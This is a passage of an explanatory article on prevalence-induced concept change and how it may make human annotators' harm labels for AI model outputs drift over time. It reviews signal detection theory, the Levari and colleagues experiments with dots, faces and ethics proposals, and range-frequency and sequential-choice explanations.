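# Prevalence-induced concept change and drift in annotators' harm judgments

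## How people sort items into harmful and harmless

Prevalence-induced concept change occurs when people widen a category as its instances become rarer, or narrow it as they become more common. Prevalence, or base rate, is the share of items in a sequence that belong to the category a person is looking for. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* after finding it in judgments of coloured dots, threatening faces and unethical research proposals. The effect is relevant to AI safety because developers rely on annotators, people paid to label items, to sort their models' output into harmful and harmless.

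Suppose half of the model replies an annotator reads in her first week are harmful. Some months later, after the developer has trained the model to behave better, only one in twenty is. In both periods she sees the same reply to a user who asked how car thieves work. It gives more detail than a newspaper would print, but too little for anyone to steal a car. She marks it as not harmful the first time, but she might mark it as harmful the second time.

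The reply and the written rules are the same as before. If the annotator now labels the reply differently, her judgment has drifted. Drift is a change over time in the label given to the same content under the same written policy. Prevalence-induced concept change would make her more likely to call the reply harmful the second time. The low-prevalence effect is the opposite pattern, in which rarity makes people say "no" more often and miss more real instances.

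### The labelling task

A developer usually starts from a written policy that sets out what counts as harmful. The annotator works through a rating queue, the sequence of items she has to label, and answers each with a yes or no or a grade on a short scale. She works quickly. In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), six university students labeled difficult prompts, which are users' requests to a model. They took a median of 57 seconds per prompt, including the time to write a sentence about what the user wanted.

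A policy leaves many decisions to the person applying it. The car-thief example comes from OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), which describes a policy that lets a model give a broad overview of commonly known methods but no highly actionable guidance. The person applying that policy has to decide where an overview stops. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't settle whether a reply may quote such language in order to teach. The paper distinguishes this ambiguity from two other reasons annotators disagree, which are mistakes about the task and real differences in values. It also acknowledges that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because clarifying a policy often requires a moral choice.

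Graded scales record the uncertainty without removing it. Ferrao and colleagues used four grades, "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful", with no explicit threshold for the middle two, and then merged them into safe and harmful for training. Annotators who disagreed about a prompt were usually only one grade apart, but that was enough to change the final label if one chose "uncertain safe" and the other "uncertain harmful". After the merge, Cohen's kappa was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary queue, because these were prompts on which an automatic classifier had been unsure. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a five-level scale, with most of the ambiguity that remained after annotators compared pairs of items lying between neighbouring levels.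 Items like these, near the category's boundary, are called borderline items, and judgments of them change most easily.

Some annotators judge safety without a policy. For one evaluation, Yuan and colleagues drew 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had three to five reviewers judge each pair of replies for safety, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), counting a 2 or above as safe. They withheld OpenAI's policy from these reviewers to learn how people outside the company see safety. Their automatic graders had the policy and had to label every borderline case safe or unsafe.

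Developers use the resulting labels for training and measurement. They use some to train classifiers, smaller models that screen the inputs and outputs of a larger one. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier trained on human labels of "safe" and "unsafe" for both prompts and replies. Developers use other labels to train reward models. Annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, the reward model learns to predict which one they would choose, and the developer trains the main model to score well with the reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) pairs a reward model with a separate cost model that scores harm.

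The last use of harm judgments is to measure how often a model produces harmful replies. In the evaluation by Yuan and colleagues, reviewers judged 90% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking safe, against 85% for the older o3. This five-point gap depends on where reviewers draw the line between "borderline unsafe" and "borderline safe". They saw the two models' replies side by side, so any shift in a reviewer's line would have applied to both. When a developer compares this month's harm rate with last year's, the line may have moved between the two measurements.

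Models now do some of the labelling too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models built to label content under a policy the user supplies.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The number of replies an annotator labels "harmful" depends on both how well she tells harmful replies from harmless ones and how readily she says "harmful". Signal detection theory separates the two, which helps describe how her labels have changed. Engineers first used the theory to describe an observer deciding whether a change in voltage was a signal or only noise, and psychologists soon applied it to human judgment. The theory starts from four possible outcomes.

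| | The reply is harmful | The reply is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator says "harmful" | Hit | False alarm |
| Annotator says "not harmful" | Miss | Correct rejection |

An annotator's hit rate, H, is the share of harmful replies that she labels harmful. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless replies that she labels harmful.

Suppose that each reply leaves her with an impression of how harmful it is. Harmful replies leave a stronger impression on average, but impressions are noisy, so the two kinds of reply form two overlapping bell curves along the same line. She says "harmful" whenever the impression passes a certain point. That point is her criterion: how much evidence she needs before saying "yes". A liberal criterion asks for little evidence and a conservative one for much. Her sensitivity is the distance between the two bell curves, and it stays the same wherever she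 puts the criterion. The usual measures are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

where d' is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z is the inverse normal transformation, which turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, one of 0.84 becomes roughly 1, and one of 0.16 roughly −1. As Huang and Ferreira (2020), in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*, explain, c is the distance between the criterion and the midpoint of the two bell curves. It is zero when a person misses harmful items at the same rate as she raises false alarms on harmless ones. Negative values are liberal and positive values conservative.

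Here is an invented case, with 1,000 replies from each of the annotator's two periods.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 500 | 50 |
| Harmless replies | 500 | 950 |
| Hits | 420 | 47 |
| Misses | 80 | 3 |
| False alarms | 80 | 315 |
| Correct rejections | 420 | 635 |
| H | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| F | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| d' | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| c | 0.00 | −0.56 |

In the early batch z(H) is 0.994 and z(F) is −0.994, so d' is 1.99 and c is zero. In the late batch z(H) is 1.555 and z(F) is −0.435, so d' is again 1.99, but c is now −(1.555 − 0.435)/2, or −0.56. The annotator tells harmful from harmless as well as she did before, but she needs less evidence to say "harmful". False alarms rise from 80 to 315 partly because there are almost twice as many harmless replies, so the rates matter more here than the counts. An annotator who had kept her old criterion would still have produced about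 152 false alarms.

A lower criterion is not necessarily a mistake. In the later period, the annotator misses 6% of harmful replies, down from 16%, and an employer who worries far more about misses than false alarms might prefer this. People can also change their criterion on purpose, to suit the value they place on hits and false alarms. Drift is a problem because nobody chose it and because labels from the two periods no longer mean the same thing.

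### Who decides what is correct

This arithmetic assumes that someone knows which replies are harmful. In some tasks, the right answer is easy to establish. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, point out that most people agree on whether a letter is a T or an L, or whether an item in a suitcase is a gun. Whether a colour is blue or a research proposal is unethical is less clear, and the standard can vary from person to person. Their own task, spotting abnormal white blood cells, falls in between. Three specialists supplied the answers, and all three agreed on only 547 of the 748 images.

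Judging whether a text is harmful is like judging whether a research proposal is unethical. No instrument measures the harmfulness of a paragraph, so a label can be "correct" only according to an agreed procedure, such as a ruling by the policy's writers, a majority vote or an average of ratings. Levari and colleagues used the average rating that a panel of online raters gave each research proposal. They called this "objective ethicality" for consistency, but said that the ratings were inherently subjective. They also declined to calculate d' and c, reasoning that questions such as "Is this proposal acceptable?" have no objectively correct answer.

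That is stricter than necessary. Huang and Ferreira face the same problem with the acceptability of sentences, which also depends on how people perceive them. They use a linguistic theory to decide which sentences ought to be acceptable, then count hits and false alarms against it. The same can be done for harm. If the policy's writers supply the answers, d' measures how well an annotator separates the replies the writers call harmful from the rest, and c measures whether the annotator is more or less willing than the writers to call a reply harmful, but neither measure shows that the writers were right. The procedure for choosing the answers also matters. Oesterling and colleagues warn that majority voting, the common practice, can silence minority views about what is harmful.

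### The response curve

Levari and colleagues used a curve that can be drawn without deciding where harmless ends and harmful begins. It plots the share of "yes" answers against the severity of the items. The curve is normally S-shaped, because almost nobody says "yes" to the mildest items, almost everybody does to the worst, and the share climbs steeply in between. Someone still has to rank the items by severity, which for harm means collecting more ratings, but that is less demanding than deciding whether each item is harmful.

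Researchers often fit the curve with a logistic function,

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x))

where x is severity, b₁ sets how steep the curve is, and the share of "yes" answers reaches 50% at x = −b₀/b₁. *Attentional modulation of contamination sensitivity*, which applies this function to mixtures of smells, gives the standard reading. If the curve moves to the left, people reach the 50% point at a lower level than before. If it flattens, they are telling the items apart less well.

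Suppose severity runs from 0 to 10, b₁ is 1.5, and an annotator's 50% point moves from 5 down to 4. The chance that a reply of severity 4.5 is labeled "harmful" rises from 32% to 68%. For a reply of severity 1 it rises from 0.2% to 1.1%, and for one of severity 9 it stays above 99%. A sideways shift therefore mainly affects borderline cases, and a developer who checked the annotator only on clear cases would conclude that nothing had changed.

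A change of criterion produces this kind of shift. In an experiment in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs sat above or below the line through the other two. When they answered "up" whenever they were unsure, instead of guessing, the curve moved sideways and kept its slope. But a shift alone is not enough to infer a change of criterion. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* found that when people had adapted to happy or sad faces, a change in perception contributed more to the shift than a change of criterion did. A shifted curve therefore shows that the annotator now calls milder replies harmful, but not whether those replies seem worse to her than they used to or she now applies a lower threshold for harm.

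A shift of this kind can happen within a single sitting, whereas concept creep happens over decades. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the widening of concepts such as "trauma" and "bullying" to cover milder cases and new kinds of case. The two may be related, since *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) mentions falling rates of violence as one possible cause of concept creep. But the paper also points to cultural and political causes unrelated to the order in which one person sees a set of items.

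## The experiments that established the effect

Levari and colleagues ran seven experiments to find out whether people widen a category within one session when its instances become scarce. Widening is sometimes sensible, as when a shopper who can't find yellow bananas counts speckled ones as ripe. But a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because assaults have become rare, and Levari and colleagues wanted to know whether people can keep a category fixed when they should. After a few exclusions, they had data from 342 Harvard students. Five experiments used coloured dots, one used faces and one used research proposals.

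### Blue dots

In Study 1, 21 students each judged 1,000 dots. Each dot appeared on a grey background for half a second, and then a question mark replaced it until the student pressed a key labelled "blue" or "not blue". The colours ran in about a hundred small steps from very purple to very blue. Levari and colleagues split this range in the middle and counted every dot from the bluer half as blue, so that they could control the prevalence of blue dots. They told the students only that some blocks of trials might contain many blue dots and others few.

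For half of the students, prevalence stayed at 50% throughout. For the other half it fell in steps.

| Trials | Share of dots from the blue half | Expected number of blue dots |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 50% | 100 |
| 201–250 | 40% | 20 |
| 251–300 | 28% | 14 |
| 301–350 | 16% | 8 |
| 351–1,000 | 6% | 39 |

Levari and colleagues then compared the first 200 trials with the last 200, plotting the share of "blue" answers for each colour. In the stable group the two curves nearly coincided. In the group with falling prevalence they diverged in the middle of the range, where students called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Because the comparison uses dots of the same colour, the change can't simply reflect the smaller number of blue dots. Tiredness and practice are also poor explanations, since the stable group also completed 1,000 trials. The last 200 trials contained only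 about 12 dots from the blue half per student, so most of the late evidence comes from dots on the purple side.

To test the difference statistically, Levari and colleagues fitted a version of the logistic curve described earlier. Clearer Thinking, a group that repeats published psychology experiments, writes out a model of this type. For the dots it comes to

log odds of "blue" = β₀ + β₁ × trial + β₂ × colour + β₃ × trial × colour

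The log odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the chance of a "blue" answer. β₂ sets how steeply P rises as the dots get bluer. β₁ lets this curve shift sideways over the trials, and β₃ lets it become steeper or flatter. Each β can differ between the stable group and the group with falling prevalence. The main statistical result of Study 1 is a difference of 12.50 between the two groups' values of β₃, with a 95% interval from 8.85 to 16.09. If the fall in prevalence had no effect, this difference would have been close to zero.

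This number is a poor guide to how far the category widened. If a curve slid sideways and kept its slope, β₁ would change but β₃ would not. A large gap in β₃ therefore shows that the two groups' curves changed in different ways, but the distance the boundary moved has to be measured on the curves themselves. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020) reran the dot task with Levari as a co-author. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, they call the coefficient uninformative as a measure of size and instead give the example of a dot a third of the way from the purplest to the bluest. When blue dots became rare, the share of young adults who called this dot blue rose from 19% in the first 200 trials to 73% in the last 200.

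### Warnings, instructions and a cash bonus

A student in Study 1 could reasonably have taken "blue" to mean "blue compared with the other dots", since nobody had told them otherwise. If so, the students whose judgments shifted made no mistake. Levari and colleagues ran two more experiments that bear on this possibility.

The 39 students in Study 2 read an accurate forecast beforehand. The decreasing group read that blue dots were "going to become less common", and the stable group read that they would stay as common as before. The decreasing group still widened the category, with a coefficient of 21.74 (17.83 to 25.77). The result shows that a warning doesn't remove the shift. A warning might still make it smaller, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no unwarned group for comparison.

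The warning was also narrower than some summaries of the work suggest. Students learned that blue dots would become rarer, but not that people tend to widen a category when this happens. In a Harvard press release carried by Medical Xpress (2018), Daniel Gilbert, one of the paper's authors, concluded that people who know about the problem can still fall into it. Study 2 supports a weaker claim, that people can widen a category even when they know its prevalence will fall. None of the seven experiments tested whether knowing about the effect itself helps people resist it, which is a pity, because a developer could easily explain the effect to annotators.

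Study 3 tested the effect of explicitly asking for consistency, using 91 students in four groups and 800 dots. Prevalence stayed at 50% for one group and fell to 6% for the other three. Of these three, one received the ordinary instructions, and another was asked to do their best to give the same answer if they saw a dot again later. The third received the same request and an offer of $10 for each of the five most consistent participants. The curves shifted in all three groups whose prevalence fell, but the coefficients differed.

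| Group with falling prevalence | Difference from the stable group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 21.98 | 18.44 to 25.49 |
| Asked to be consistent | 27.84 | 23.72 to 31.88 |
| Asked to be consistent, with a bonus | 15.34 | 12.13 to 18.38 |

The article reports only that the effect appeared in every group. The supplement adds that the three groups also differed from one another, and that any of these differences is unlikely to be due to chance. Taken at face value, the bonus reduced the effect by about 30% compared with ordinary instructions, while a request for consistency without money increased it by about 27%. That increase is hard to explain, and Levari and colleagues offer no explanation. The percentages also have the same problem as the coefficient, since a smaller value need not mean that the boundary moved less. Neither the request nor the money seems to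 have removed the shift, but the money may have weakened it, so it would be too strong to say that incentives don't work.

Levari (2018), in *Your brain is always looking for problems, according to new research*, also argues that the shift probably isn't entirely under conscious control, because if it were, people would have stayed consistent to collect the bonus. That is plausible, but the prize was only $10 and only five people could win it. Even students who badly wanted the prize may have been unable to stay consistent. They had no way to compare the dot on the screen with one they had judged several hundred trials earlier, so they couldn't notice that their answers were changing.

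Study 3 at least addresses the worry about what "blue" meant. Students who had agreed to treat the same dot in the same way still failed to do so. Their shift was an error by the standard they had been given, which makes them a better model for annotators, whose employers expect a policy to keep the same meaning over time.

### A sudden drop, and a rise

In the earlier experiments, prevalence fell in steps over 150 trials, so people may have adjusted only because they didn't notice each small change. Study 4 tested whether a sudden drop would alert them. Of its 37 students, one group had the usual gradual decrease, another went straight from 50% to 6% at trial 201, and a third had stable prevalence. The gradual group differed from the stable group by 15.92, and the abrupt group differed from the stable group by 15.26. The gap between the gradual and abrupt groups was 0.66, with an interval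 from −3.96 to 5.34, so there was no sign that a sudden drop reduces the effect. With about a dozen students per group, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Study 5 reversed the schedule, making blue dots more common over time. For the 11 or so students in its experimental group, only 6% of the first 200 dots were blue. The share then rose to 16%, 28%, 40% and finally 50%, where it stayed from trial 351. These students became less likely to call dots from the middle of the range blue (coefficient −8.13, −12.31 to −4.05), which means their category of blue narrowed.

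Because the boundary can move both ways, developers need to watch for drift in queues where harmful content is common as well as those where it is rare. An annotator who goes from ordinary traffic to a batch of deliberately provoked harmful replies might become more lenient, and her labels from the two batches would then not be comparable.

### Threatening faces

Finding blue dots is an artificial task, and colour may be a special case. Study 6 tested a social judgment instead. Levari and colleagues took computer-generated faces that people in earlier research had rated for how threatening they looked. They used morphing software to blend the highest-rated and lowest-rated faces into one another, producing a series of 60 faces from harmless to menacing. The steps between the two ends of the scale therefore came from the software rather than from raters' opinions.

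Forty-eight students judged 800 of these images, each shown for half a second, as "threat" or "no threat". In the decreasing group, the share of faces from the threatening half fell from 50% to 6%, on the same schedule as the dots in Study 3. By the end, these students were calling some faces threats that they would have judged non-threatening at the start. Students in the stable group judged the same faces the same way as before. The coefficient was 4.84 (3.12 to 6.53). Comparing it with the much larger coefficients for dots means little, because a step between two faces is a different unit from a step between two colours.

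Judging threat is closer to judging harm than judging colour is, but a student who sees a face for half a second is still reporting a visual impression. Levari recalls that the team wondered at this point whether the effect was just an oddity of the visual system.

### An ethics board

In Study 7, each student played a member of an institutional review board, the committee that decides whether researchers may carry out a study on people, and read 240 short proposals, approving or rejecting each one. Levari writes that the team doubted the effect would appear here, because a person who thinks violence is wrong today should still think so tomorrow, however much violence she sees in between.

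Levari and colleagues wrote 381 proposals of 5 to 37 words each. To measure how unethical each one was, they recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They paid each rater a dollar to read 76 proposals and rate whether each proposed experiment should be allowed, from 1 ("Definitely not") to 7 ("Definitely"). All raters saw the same 15 proposals so that the researchers could check agreement. The researchers divided the other 366 into six sets and gave each rater one set, so about 60 people rated each of those proposals. After dropping five raters who failed an attention check, they sorted the proposals into three categories by average rating.

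| Category | Average rating | Number used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Above 6 | 113 | People list the cities they would most like to visit and what they would do there |
| Ambiguous | Above 4, up to 6 | 80 | People are "given a plant and told that it is a natural remedy for itching", but the plant causes itching |
| Unethical | 4 or below | 80 | People lick frozen human faeces, and the researchers measure how much mouthwash they use afterwards |

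The midpoint of this 1-to-7 scale is 4, so every "ambiguous" proposal had an average rating on the side of allowing it, and a student who rejected the itching plant was being stricter than the average rater. Levari and colleagues also kept the proposals in each category whose ratings varied least. An ambiguous proposal was therefore closer to one that most people would allow with some reluctance than to one that half of them found fine and half found appalling. Annotators of model output encounter both kinds, and Study 7 provides little evidence about content that splits opinion.

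The supplement describes the raters as in very close agreement, based on a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 for the 15 shared proposals. Alpha is a measure of reliability with a maximum of 1. It rises with the number of scores that go into it, so it can be high even when any two people disagree a fair amount. That is not a serious problem for this experiment, because the averages only have to put the proposals in a sensible order, and few readers will dispute an order that puts travel wishes ahead of the mouthwash study.

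Eighty-four students took part. In the stable group, each category made up a third of the proposals throughout. In the decreasing group, the share of unethical proposals was 33.3% for the first 96 trials, then 25%, 16.6% and 8.3% for 24 trials each, and about 4% for the last 72, or an average of only three unethical proposals per student.

Students in Study 7 probably never read the same proposal twice, since the decreasing schedule calls for about 47 unethical proposals, which together with all 80 ambiguous and all 113 ethical ones make 240. If so, this evidence differs in kind from the evidence on dots, where only a hundred shades were used over 800 or 1,000 trials and the same colours repeated many times. A student who became stricter in Study 7 did so on new proposals whose average ratings resembled those of earlier ones. That is a reasonable way to detect a moving standard, but it relies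 on the ratings being accurate, which showing the same text twice would not require.

Levari and colleagues compared the first 48 proposals with the last 48. Students in the stable group were as likely to reject ambiguous proposals at the end as at the beginning, while students in the decreasing group were more likely to reject them at the end (coefficient 5.10, interval 3.09 to 7.10). "Ambiguous", the word the paper uses when reporting the results, describes these proposals better than "innocuous", which appears in the abstract and which Gilbert used in the Harvard Gazette (2018). The students became stricter about studies with something to object to, such as giving people a rash under false pretences, but did not start rejecting questions about travel.

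The shift also seems to have been milder than for colours. Devine and colleagues, who repeated the ethics task too, give the example of a proposal about a third of the way up the scale from unethical to ethical. As unethical proposals became rare, the share of young adults who rejected it rose from 33% to 50%, an increase of 17 percentage points, compared with 54 for their purplish dot. They call these examples anecdotal, and one dot and one proposal can't establish a ratio. But they note that the ethics task produced the smallest effects in the original data, and that students took longest over it. About 5 seconds passed between proposals, compared with roughly 850 milliseconds between dots. The original experiments can't show whether the slower pace weakened the shift, because colour and ethics differ in so many other ways. Pace could matter for annotators, who may spend most of a minute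 on an item.

### How far the results reach

The samples were small and similar. Study 1 had ten or eleven students in each group, everyone in all seven experiments attended the same university, and the average age in each experiment was between 18 and 23. Each student made hundreds of judgments, so the experiments measure these students' judgments quite precisely, but it is less certain that the results apply to other people. However, Levari and colleagues reported every exclusion, looked at the data only after they had finished recruiting, and found the shift in all five experiments with dots. Attempts by others to find the shift with colours have had mixed results. Lukas Röseler mentions in a 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that seeks partners for new replications, that a supervised student failed to replicate Study 1 with online participants. *The effect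 of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two experiments in which the shift did appear.

The students in the dot experiments also never learned whether their answers were right, as Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. When they gave people feedback after every dot, the shift went in the opposite direction. The original findings therefore apply most directly to annotators who seldom hear whether a label was correct.

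Each experiment took place in a single laboratory visit, whereas annotators work for weeks or months and see other things on their nights and weekends off. Albrecht and Spektor note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that it is unclear whether the shift permanently changes the category or depends on what a person has just seen. If the shift fades overnight, an annotator might start each morning with her old standard and drift from it again during the day, but if it lasts, small changes could add up over a year. The seven experiments are compatible with both possibilities. Prevalence in them also never fell below about 4%, so they don't show how people judge when one item in a thousand is harmful.

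Levari and colleagues tested whether warnings, instructions and incentives could prevent the shift only with people who judged coloured dots, not with those who judged faces or proposals. The common claim that the effect survives warnings and incentives has therefore been shown only for judgments of whether dots are blue, which don't resemble judgments of harm. The effect might or might not survive them when people judge harm. People can give reasons for rejecting a proposal and remember them, which might make it easier to stay consistent when asked. But reasons are flexible, and someone who has become stricter can usually find one for rejecting a proposal.

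The students had no written standard and relied on their own idea of what was blue, threatening or unethical, whereas an annotator works from a written policy that may run to many pages. Levari suggests that people who need to be consistent should define their categories as clearly as they can and write down at the start what counts, but none of the seven experiments tested this.

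## Why the category widens

A person who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would narrow a category when its instances became rare. Consider again the invented annotator whose late batch held 50 harmful replies and 950 harmless ones. Nearly all her opportunities for error are now false alarms, so she would do best to ask for more evidence before saying "harmful". Signal detection theory puts the criterion that minimises total errors at

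c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

where p is prevalence. With p = 0.05 and d' = 1.99, c is 1.48. She would then make about 40 errors in the batch, against 160 if she had kept her old criterion of zero and 318 at the liberal criterion of −0.56. Most of the 40 would be misses, which an employer might not accept. But even an annotator who dreaded misses, and so had a liberal criterion from the start, would have reason to raise it as harmful replies became rare. A wish to be accurate therefore can't explain why people lower it.

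Albrecht and Spektor had the same difficulty with a neural network. They trained a small LSTM, a type of network that keeps a short memory of earlier inputs, to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a lower and an upper category. The first 500 training numbers were spread evenly, and 90% of the next 500 came from the lower half. On an even mix, the trained network favoured neither category. On a lopsided mix, it correctly classified only 61% of the items in the rare category and almost never put a common item there. It therefore applied the rare category too narrowly, whereas Levari's students had come to apply it too broadly. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that simple learning from a sequence may not be enough to produce the human effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network was trained with the correct answer to every item and the students were never told whether they were right.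 The network's result still fits the arithmetic above, since training for accuracy favours the common category.

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why the category widens. People may judge each item relative to the others they have seen. The last few items and answers may shift their next answer in either direction. Or they may notice that they are saying "yes" less often, suspect their standard is off and adjust it.

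### Judging an item by its place among the others

The psychologist Allen Parducci published range-frequency theory in 1965, long before anyone had named prevalence-induced concept change. It concerns how people sort things that differ along one dimension, such as size or severity. According to the theory, a judgment is a compromise between two ways of placing an item:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgment, from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the mildest and the most severe items seen so far. F is its rank, the share of items seen so far that are milder (not the false-alarm rate, which is also written F). The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts relative to rank.

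Someone's position in a range can differ a lot from their rank. In a firm where pay runs from £20,000 to £100,000, an employee on £40,000 is a quarter of the way up the range, but if most of her colleagues earn less, she is in the top half by rank. On this theory, whether she thinks of herself as well paid depends on both.

Suppose that replies range in severity from 0 to 100 and are spread evenly within each half of that range. An annotator gives position (R) and rank (F) equal weight, so w = 0.5, and labels a reply "harmful" when J exceeds 0.5. While half of the replies fall in the upper half of the range, position and rank are equal, so her boundary is at severity 50. A reply of severity 40, for example, has R = 0.4 and F = 0.4, so J = 0.4 and she does not label it harmful.

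Then prevalence falls to 6%. The reply of severity 40 is still 40% of the way up the range, but 94% of all replies now lie below 50, and four-fifths of those are milder than this one. Its rank is therefore 0.94 × 0.8, or 0.752. J rises to 0.576, and she calls the reply harmful. For any reply of severity x in the lower half, F is (1 − p)x/50, and setting J equal to 0.5 gives the new boundary:

x = 50 / [w + 2(1 − w)(1 − p)]

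With w = 0.5 and p = 0.06, this is 50/1.44, or about 34.7. She now flags about 35% of replies, although only 6% of replies come from the upper half. She would have passed the other 29 in every hundred before. How far the boundary moves depends on w.

| Weight on position (w) | Boundary at 50% prevalence | Boundary at 6% prevalence | Share flagged at 6% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 6% |
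| 0.75 | 50 | 41.0 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 34.7 | 35% |
| 0.25 | 50 | 30.1 | 43% |
| 0 | 50 | 26.6 | 50% |

Someone who judged items by position alone would not change their judgments, while someone who judged by rank alone would keep flagging half of the items however mild they became.

The formula also implies that the boundary moves mostly before the category becomes very rare. With equal weights, the boundary is at 41.0 when prevalence reaches 28%, 37.3 at 16% and 34.7 at 6%. If prevalence then fell to 0.1%, the boundary would move only to 33.4. If the formula is right, the laboratory studies, which stopped at around 4%, captured nearly all of the shift. But this assumes the annotator still remembers how bad the worst replies were. If those replies disappeared and she forgot them, her range would shrink to 0–50, a reply of severity 25 would be in the middle by both position and rank, and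 the boundary would fall to 25.

Because the range matters as well as the ranks, the theory suggests a way to cancel the shift. An experimenter could make the rare category rarer while making its worst members more extreme. Borderline items would then rank higher but sit lower in the range, and these changes would have opposing effects on judgments. Levari (2022) tested this idea in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change*. According to Albrecht and Spektor, Levari extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept the same relative position, which reduced or eliminated the shift.

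The worked example shows roughly how strong such a manipulation has to be. If the upper half runs from 50 to 200 instead of from 50 to 100, with prevalence at 6%, a reply of severity 40 keeps its rank of 0.752, but its position drops from 0.4 to 0.2. The boundary is then at 42.0, which undoes about half of the shift. Bringing it back to 50 would require replies of severity 833 if position and rank had equal weight, but only about 142 if position had a weight of 0.75. So if a modest extension removes the effect completely, people must be relying on position much more than on rank.

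The best evidence for range-frequency theory is that it predicted a result few people would guess. Showing someone worse examples of a rare category, without showing more of them, keeps the category from widening. Proposals to add severe items to rating queues are based on the same reasoning.

Albrecht and Spektor argue that the theory also explains why instructions and rewards failed to stop the shift, because people would be placing items relative to their surroundings automatically. But the bonus in Study 3 may have weakened the shift, and an automatic process should not respond to money. Albrecht and Spektor themselves raise the objection that the effect seems to appear in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's. Range and rank are the same kind of quantity in both cases, so the theory needs something extra to explain the difference, such as what people have learned about bodies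 from the media.

It is also unclear how people would apply the formula in their heads. Taken literally, it requires them to remember everything they have seen. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, doubt that anyone does this, partly because people who see a set of items tend to remember summaries, such as its average and range, rather than the items themselves. They suggest that the theory may describe the result of people's categorising better than the process. A related theory, decision by sampling, requires less memory because a person recalls only a handful of earlier items and counts how many of them the current one exceeds. If an annotator recalls ten earlier replies at random, a new reply of severity 40 will exceed about four of them when prevalence is 50% and seven or eight when it is 6%. The count would give her roughly the right rank without her having to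 calculate it from every reply she has seen.

### The push from recent items and answers

Robert Wilson, a psychologist who later worked on the study of older adults with Devine, started from the observation that people's judgments in a long series are never independent of one another. In his 2018 preprint *Sequential choice effects predict prevalence-induced concept change*, he modelled each answer in the data of Levari and colleagues as a response to the current item, the items just before it and the answers just before it. Devine and colleagues set out the model, which in slightly different notation is

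P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x + b₂X + b₃A))

Here x is the value of the current item, such as how blue a dot is. X is a weighted sum of the earlier items, and A is a weighted sum of the earlier answers. The weights shrink by a factor of λ, a number below 1, with each step back in the sequence. Items and answers each have their own λ, which brings the total to six quantities to estimate for each person.

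The two sums have opposite effects. After a run of very blue dots, the next dot looks less blue by contrast, so b₂ is negative. People also tend to repeat their answers, so a run of "blue" answers makes another more likely and b₃ is positive. When blue dots become rare, most recent dots are purple, which makes an in-between dot look bluer. But most recent answers are "not blue", which makes another "not blue" more likely. The category widens if the contrast effect is stronger than the tendency to repeat answers.

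In the worked example, the average severity of recent replies drops from 50 to 28 (0.94 × 25 + 0.06 × 75) when prevalence falls. If contrast moved an annotator's boundary half as far as the average, the boundary would drop from 50 to 39. Her string of "not harmful" answers would then move it partway back up.

This model does not need to change when prevalence changes. Even in a sequence with a steady 50% of blue dots, chance produces stretches with several purple ones in a row, and the model measures how people respond after such stretches. The model treats a fall in prevalence as a very long purple stretch. Wilson found these sequential effects while prevalence was fixed, and he could use people's behaviour in those conditions to predict how large the shift would be when prevalence fell. He reported that the same effects accounted for the shift in colours, faces and research proposals.

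This prediction is more convincing than a model fitted to the data afterwards. It shows that the cause of the shift is already present before prevalence changes, which fits a small, steady influence from recent items much better than a deliberate decision to redefine "blue". It does less to rule out range-frequency theory. A person who relies heavily on comparison would be sensitive both to the last few items and to the ranks of everything seen in the past ten minutes, so her sensitivity to recent items would predict her long-term shift even if the two had partly separate causes.

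Devine and colleagues later fitted the model to their own data, with mixed results. In the dot task, older adults gave more weight to their recent answers than young adults did and shifted less, as the model implies. But the weight on recent answers was also higher in the groups whose prevalence fell than in those whose prevalence stayed the same. If sequential effects are a fixed habit, the weight should not depend on whether prevalence falls. Long runs of "not blue" answers may distort the estimate, or people may repeat themselves more when one answer dominates. In the ethics task, the young adults became stricter and the older adults showed no significant change, yet the model's estimates for the two age groups hardly differed, so the model does not explain why the older adults stayed steady.

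Wilson suspected that the slower pace of the ethics task might explain its smaller effect. The equation can't capture an effect of pace, because its weights shrink with each judgment regardless of how long the judgment takes. It makes the same prediction whether an annotator spends one second or one minute on each reply. If pace does matter, the influence of earlier items must fade with time, and X and A would need to change to reflect that.

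### Noticing too few "yes" answers

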